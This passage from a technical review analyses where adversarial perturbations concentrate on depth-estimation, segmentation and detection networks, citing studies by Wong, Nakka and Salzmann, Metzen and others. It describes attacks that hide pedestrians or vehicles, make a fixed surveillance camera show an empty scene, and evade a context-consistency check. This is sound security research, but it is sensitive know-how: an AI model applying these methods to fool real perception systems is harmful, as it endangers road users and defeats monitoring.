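| True | 19.6 / 29.1 | 37.9 / 24.7 | 36.8 / 19.0 |

Without a map, the attack spread its changes almost evenly. A random map raised the success rate by four to five points, so an uneven perturbation was more effective even when its location was barely related to importance. The true map added another five to ten points, which is good evidence that location matters too.

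The results for the inverted map are less clear. On CIFAR-10, it did better than no map and about as well as a random one, even though it moved changes away from the important pixels. On ImageNet, it barely altered the share of changes on the most important 10% of pixels, so its low success rate there is weak evidence about the effect of avoiding them.

More concentration did not always improve the attack. When Shirian and Vadaei strengthened the steering on CIFAR-10, the share on the most important pixels rose from 28.2% to 30.2%, but the success rate fell from 20.6% to 14.7%. Emphasizing location too much can evidently make the attack less effective at raising the loss.

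A better algorithm can also matter more than the importance map. ℓ1-APGD, an attack designed for limits on the total absolute change, uses no map. When Shirian and Vadaei adapted it to the same limits, it succeeded on 32.6% of images for one CIFAR-10 model, compared with 18.0% for their steered attack. On an ImageNet model, the rates were 69.0% and 36.0%.

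## Where perturbations on dense models concentrate

On dense models, white-box perturbations often concentrate on edges, on the object under attack and on the surroundings the model uses to interpret that object. The shape of black-box perturbations depends mostly on the search method that produced them. The attacker's goal and update rule also affect where both kinds of perturbation concentrate, so the model isn't always sensitive in the areas that change most.

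### Edges and roads in depth estimation

A perturbation map is most informative when each step of the attack is proportional to the gradient, because a sign-based attack changes nearly every pixel by the same amount. In their white-box attack on depth models, Wong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the gradient and clipped only the changes that exceeded the limit. Their perturbation is therefore strong mostly where the predicted depth is highly sensitive to small changes, although clipping over 500 steps flattens the highest peaks.

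Perturbations designed to make a whole street scene appear closer or farther, with an ℓ∞ limit of up to 0.02, lay mainly along object boundaries, but also concentrated on the road. Wong and colleagues conclude that depth models rely heavily on edges to judge the scale of a scene. They amplified the printed perturbation maps by an unstated factor, so readers cannot tell from the maps how large the changes are.

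Perturbations that made a scene appear closer were in similar regions to those that made it appear farther away. In one example, Wong and colleagues added the two perturbations together and they nearly cancelled, returning the predicted depth close to the original. The two attacks must have changed much the same pixels in opposite directions, which suggests that the location of the perturbations depended on the model's sensitivity and their signs on the attack's goal.

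Harder goals required larger perturbations overall. At the largest limit, the reported average absolute change was 0.016 for rescaling the scene by 10%, 0.033 for mirroring it from left to right and 0.035 for replacing it with a different scene. The last two figures exceed the limit of 0.02 for a single colour value, so they presumably sum the changes to the three colour values of each pixel. If so, the average colour value changed by 27% of the limit for rescaling and 58% for replacement. Perturbation maps for the same model can therefore look very different depending on the attacker's goal.

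The maps showed only faint perturbations on white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, and this has no good explanation yet. Wong and colleagues suspected that it was because white is at the edge of the brightness range, but black vehicles received strong perturbations even though black is at the other edge.

### Removing one car or cyclist

To make a single object disappear, Wong and colleagues built a depth map without it, filling the gap by interpolating between the depths along its outline. They then computed a perturbation that moved the model's prediction towards this map. Most of the perturbation fell on the object, but some fell on the surroundings, including places far from the object. When the goal was to move an object to another part of the scene, the perturbation was concentrated on both the object and its intended new location.

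They then tested whether the attack needed both the object and its surroundings. They computed one perturbation restricted to pixels inside the object's mask and another restricted to pixels outside it. Unlike cutting a finished perturbation in two, this lets each attack adapt to its restriction. The test therefore measures what an attacker could achieve from each region, not how much each region contributed to the original attack.

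Changing only pixels inside the mask made some objects, including one cyclist, disappear completely from the depth map. Other objects lost only their outer part. Changing only pixels outside the mask made parts of the object disappear, even though its own pixels were unchanged. Wong and colleagues give only example pictures, without success rates, so their results show that both effects can happen but not how often.

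The outside attack could also change many more pixels. If an object covers 2% of the image, the rest has 49 times as many pixels, so under the same ℓ∞ limit a perturbation there can have seven times the ℓ2 norm. The outside attack still left parts of the object in place, which suggests that changes on the object have more effect per pixel.

Changing one kind of object was also harder than changing the whole scene. When the target was a 10% change in depth, the remaining error was about 6% for people and traffic signs and about 1% for vehicles and vegetation. For the whole scene, it was below 0.5% at the largest perturbation limit. Wong and colleagues suggest that because the network uses context, altering one region also affects the others.

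### How context carries a change across the image

A segmentation network's design largely determines how far the effect of a local change can spread. A plain convolutional network computes each pixel's label from a limited window around that pixel, so changes outside the window do not affect that label. Later designs added context modules that use information from farther away.

One such module averages the features over a large region and gives the average to every location in it. Suppose a feature map has 100 locations, and a perturbation raises the features at two of them by 10. The average over the whole map rises by 0.2, and the module passes this increase to all 100 locations. The effect on distant pixels grows with both the area and the strength of the change.

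Attention modules replace the plain average with a weighted one, in which the weights depend on the image:

output at location i = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + … + wᵢₙvₙ

Here vⱼ is the feature at location j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that location i gives it. If all 100 weights are 0.01, the result is again 0.2. But a perturbation can also change the weights. If all the features were equal at first, and the perturbation raises the weights of the two altered locations to 0.25 each, the output rises by 5, which is 25 times as much. A small patch can then strongly influence the whole image.

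### Changing the background to hide the vehicles

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested attacks on five segmentation networks. FCN has no special context module, DRN uses filters with gaps, PSPNet averages over regions of several sizes, and PSANet and DANet use attention. The attacks used one mask for the pixels the attacker may change and another for the pixels whose labels should change. In an indirect attack, the two masks do not overlap.

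Nakka and Salzmann's main goal was to give moving objects, such as cars, the label of the nearest background class while changing only static parts of the scene, such as road and buildings. The loss also favored keeping all other labels unchanged, and more than 98% of them were. They used 150 Cityscapes images, reduced to 512 × 1024 pixels, in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area.

The attack could then change only pixels at least a certain distance from any moving object. The table gives the percentage of object pixels that took on the desired background label under an ℓ∞ attack, which stopped once this percentage reached 90%.

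| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

FCN was vulnerable only to changes close to the objects, while PSANet still mislabelled almost half of the object pixels when the nearest change was 150 pixels away. All five networks faced the same attack, so the differences between rows are good evidence of differences between the networks. The fall along each row is harder to interpret because a larger minimum distance also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change.

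The norm used to measure the perturbation can also affect how far a network's sensitivity seems to extend. Under an ℓ2 attack with a minimum distance of 100 pixels, PSPNet's figure fell from 60% to 23%, while PSANet's stayed almost the same at 66%.

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but their results fit an explanation based on context better than one based on accuracy. DRN had a slightly lower mIoU than FCN on clean images (0.64 vs. 0.66) but was much more vulnerable at 50 pixels. DANet's mIoU was only slightly higher than both, at 0.67, but it was far more vulnerable than either.

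### Finding the most effective background patches

These experiments fixed in advance where the attacker could make changes. To find the best places, Nakka and Salzmann divided the static background into patches of 60 × 120 pixels and minimised

λ₂·(‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂) + λ₁·‖δ‖₂² + attack loss

where δₜ is the part of the perturbation in patch t. The first term charges for every patch in use. Because its norms are not squared, it still has a noticeable cost when a patch contains only a small change, so the optimisation tends to empty weak patches completely. The attack then keeps the strongest patches and computes a new perturbation within them, without the first term.

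When the attack could change only 5% of the static background, it gave the desired label to 44% of the object pixels in PSANet, 21% in PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% in DRN and 1% in FCN. With 25% of the background, the figures were 78% for PSANet, 70% for PSPNet, 64% for DANet, 23% for DRN and 12% for FCN. The Pascal VOC results printed for FCN and PSANet are identical to the Cityscapes results in every entry. This looks like a copying error, so the Pascal VOC results can't count as independent confirmation.

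The patches reflect sensitivity, since the optimisation selected them from the whole background, but their rectangular shape and small number come from the method. At each step, Nakka and Salzmann also set every change below 0.005 (about 1.3 brightness levels) to zero, which removes any faint perturbation between the patches.

Concentrating the perturbation made it larger. On PSANet, an attack on the whole static background mislabelled 12% of all image pixels, using perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of 1.14 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.02. The patch attack mislabelled 10% with perturbations four to five times as large (5.10 and 0.10). The two attacks used different optimisers, which may account for part of the gap, but a larger perturbation is to be expected because forbidding changes to some pixels can never reduce the smallest size that works.

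Local attacks were also harder to detect. One existing detector compares predictions from overlapping crops of the image. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.89 against attacks on the whole image, but only 0.50 to 0.59 against the patch attack. Nakka and Salzmann's detector, which uses the network's internal features, scored 0.87 to 1.00 against the same patches.

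### One patch for every image

Nakka and Salzmann also computed a single universal patch for each network, using 100 Cityscapes images, and tested it on 400 others. They always placed the patch in the centre of the image because learning its position was unstable, so its location doesn't show where the networks are most sensitive. The table gives the percentage of all pixels whose label changed, including those under the patch.

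| Network | Patch covers 1.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| DRN | 3 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| DANet | 4 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| PSPNet | 3 | 11 | 27 | 83 |
| PSANet | 37 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

Nakka and Salzmann found that a patch covering only 2.3% of the image made PSANet mislabel most of the image, but most of PSPNet's labels changed only when the patch was four times as large. They nevertheless describe both models as vulnerable at the smaller size. Like PSANet, DANet uses attention, but it was no more vulnerable than PSPNet to any of the larger patches, so attention alone does not explain PSANet's result.

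The patch covered 2.3% of the image and had an ℓ∞ size of 0.30, or about 76 brightness levels. Its ℓ2 size was between 37.2 and 38.6, depending on the network. That is almost as large as the 39.3 produced by changing every value in a 512 × 1024 colour image by 8 levels, the usual budget for perturbing a whole image.

### Universal perturbations that resemble their target

A perturbation can also cover the whole image and still have a clear spatial structure. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, computed one perturbation meant to make a network produce the same class map for any photograph. They used the correct class map of an unrelated street scene as the target and attacked FCN-8s, a convolutional network, on Cityscapes images. An attacker could use such a perturbation to make the output for a fixed surveillance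 camera always show an empty scene.

They computed the average gradient over 2,975 training images, took 60 steps of one brightness level using only its signs, and clipped the result to an ℓ∞ limit. On unseen images, the percentage of pixels that received the target's label rose with this limit:

| Limit in brightness levels | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with the target label | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |

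Metzen and colleagues showed the perturbation unmagnified at a limit of 20 and magnified four times at a limit of 10. They found it fairly easy to recognise the target scene in the pattern. Buildings and fences in the target, for example, corresponded to mostly horizontal and vertical edges in the perturbation. A further test supports this judgement by eye. When they gave the network the perturbation without a photograph, its output strongly resembled the target class map.

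The attacker's target map determines where patterns such as the fences appear. The kind of pattern is better evidence about the network, because it suggests which features the network associates with each class. Metzen and colleagues propose that the attack exploits the network's robustness to changes in contrast. If the network recognises a fence at low contrast, faint fence-like lines may outweigh the much stronger structures in the photograph.

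Another attack aimed to hide all pedestrians and leave the other labels unchanged. To keep the perturbation from fitting the training images too closely, the attack computed a tile of 512 × 512 pixels and repeated it, so each 1024 × 512 image contained two copies side by side. At a perturbation limit of 10, this hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels in unseen images and preserved 86% of the background labels. The magnified perturbation has a repeating pattern because of the tiling, not because of where pedestrians usually stand.

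The effect of the perturbation's structure depended partly on the network. When Metzen and colleagues added the perturbation for the fixed target scene to images for PSPNet, the network's mIoU fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap between its output and the target scene was only 9.5%. PSPNet did not label the patterns as the intended buildings and fences.

### Inside and outside detection boxes

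Object detectors also use pixels outside the bounding box. In Navaratnarajah's single-step tests on YOLO, changes outside the box removed some detections, though fewer than changes inside it.

A defence can give the attacker a further reason to change the background. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, attacked a version of the detector Faster R-CNN with a check for objects that do not fit their surroundings. If an attacker turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign but leaves the intersection around it unchanged, the check may notice that these rarely occur together. Their attack has three steps:

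1. Perturb the image until the detector gives the object the desired label.
2. Look for small changes to the detector's internal description of each region's context that would satisfy the check.
3. Perturb the image further so that the detector produces both the desired labels and these altered descriptions.

In most settings the attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time. The attack's last step has to alter the context of every region, so the changes can spread well beyond the sign. Some of that spread would come from evading the check, even if a more local perturbation could have fooled the detector.

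Xie and colleagues found that shuffling whole rows and columns of a perturbation almost eliminated the damage, but this does not show whether location alone matters. Shuffling moves the changes to new places and also breaks up the pattern of signs between neighbouring pixels, and either effect could explain the result. One could separate the two effects by reversing random signs while leaving every change in place, which would keep the map of energy the same.

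Some recent work measures texture instead of location. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) ran white-box attacks on a convolutional network that finds faint objects in CT scans of a test body. They calculated 93 image features for 723 pairs of original and attacked scans. Overall brightness statistics barely changed, but some texture features differed between successful and failed attacks.

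The largest difference was in a measure of asymmetry in the brightness of neighbouring pixels. This measure rose by about 35% in successful single-step attacks on the network's confidence score, but hardly changed in attacks on the predicted position. The choice of target can therefore affect the texture of the perturbation even when the network is the same. The smaller differences are weaker evidence, because Balli and colleagues counted any gap in average change above 3% as relevant, and with 93 features some gaps of that size could arise by chance. The features describe each scan as a whole, so they cannot show whether the changes were concentrated around the object.

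### Separating the model from the method

Keeping the model fixed and changing the attack can show what causes a pattern. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* did this with query attacks on SegFormer, a transformer, under a budget of 8 levels. Bandits, which shares its gradient estimates between neighbouring pixels, left coloured blocks. SignHunter, which flips the signs of whole groups of values, left coloured strips. The paper's own attack, DLA, left thin lines.

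After 200 queries on Cityscapes, SegFormer's mIoU was 36.14% under Bandits and 34.18% under SignHunter. The two attacks did almost the same damage, but their perturbation patterns were clearly different. Since the model and the budget were the same, this difference must come from the attacks' search methods.

The amount of damage can still reflect some properties of the model. Vertical lines lowered SegFormer's score on Cityscapes more than horizontal ones did. The paper attributes this to the fixed shape of the images, which are twice as wide as they are high, so an attacker using vertical lines has twice as many signs to choose from. Greater sensitivity to vertical structure could also explain the difference.

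Query attacks can also be local because the attacker decided where to search. Liang and colleagues placed their rectangles near objects, and Hu and colleagues used a mask around objects. FIGA, a white-box attack, makes sparse changes when attacking SAM because it keeps only the steepest gradient entries. In all these cases the method determines how local the perturbation is, although FIGA still uses the gradient to select which pixels to change.

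Nakka and Salzmann took the opposite approach, keeping the attack fixed and changing the model across five networks. The table below lists what probably shaped the maps and patterns in each study.

| Study | Access | Norm and goal | Magnification in print | Where the changes lie | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Weights | ℓ∞ up to 5 levels; rescale the scene | Amplified, factor not given | Object boundaries and road | Mostly the model's sensitivity |
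| Nakka and Salzmann, adaptive patches | Weights | ℓ2 with a charge per patch; hide vehicles | Not stated | A few background patches | Sensitivity for position, method for shape |
| Metzen and colleagues, fixed target | Weights | ℓ∞ of 10 or 20 levels; produce one class map | 4 times at 10, none at 20 | Whole image, with the target's structure | Goal for position, model for texture |
| *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* | Predicted labels | ℓ∞ of 8 levels; lower mIoU | Not stated | Blocks, strips or lines | Search pattern |

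Transfer attacks don't fit neatly into either group, because they compute the perturbation with white-box access to a surrogate model. A map of the perturbation therefore shows where the surrogate is sensitive. The perturbation may be just as local as one computed on the victim, but it is useful evidence about the victim only if the two models are sensitive in the same places.

Two models can be sensitive in the same places even if perturbations transfer poorly between them. For example, the perturbations (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) on a four-pixel image have identical energy maps, with all their energy in the first two pixels. But they are perpendicular, so under the linear approximation, a model that responds only to the first would not respond to the second. Xie and colleagues assume that different architectures produce roughly perpendicular perturbations, because perturbations computed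 on one usually had little effect on another. Those perturbations could still have fallen on the same objects and edges.

The evidence on transformers is mixed. SegFormer was the most robust of the five models in the query tests, which *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* attributes to self-attention. But a patch that Shekhar and colleagues computed on SegFormer's own weights almost halved the model's mIoU while covering about 2% of the image. Resistance to weak patterns over the whole image therefore does not guarantee resistance to a strong local patch. Neither experiment shows where SegFormer is most sensitive, because the attack method set the shape of the perturbations in the query tests and the patch had a fixed position.

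None of these studies compares the locality of white-box and black-box perturbations on the same model at the same level of success. To do so, an experimenter could give both attackers the same ℓ2 objective, stop each one when mIoU falls to the same value, and measure how much of each perturbation's energy lies on objects and near their boundaries. Repeating the black-box attack with several search patterns would show how much the result depends on the search.
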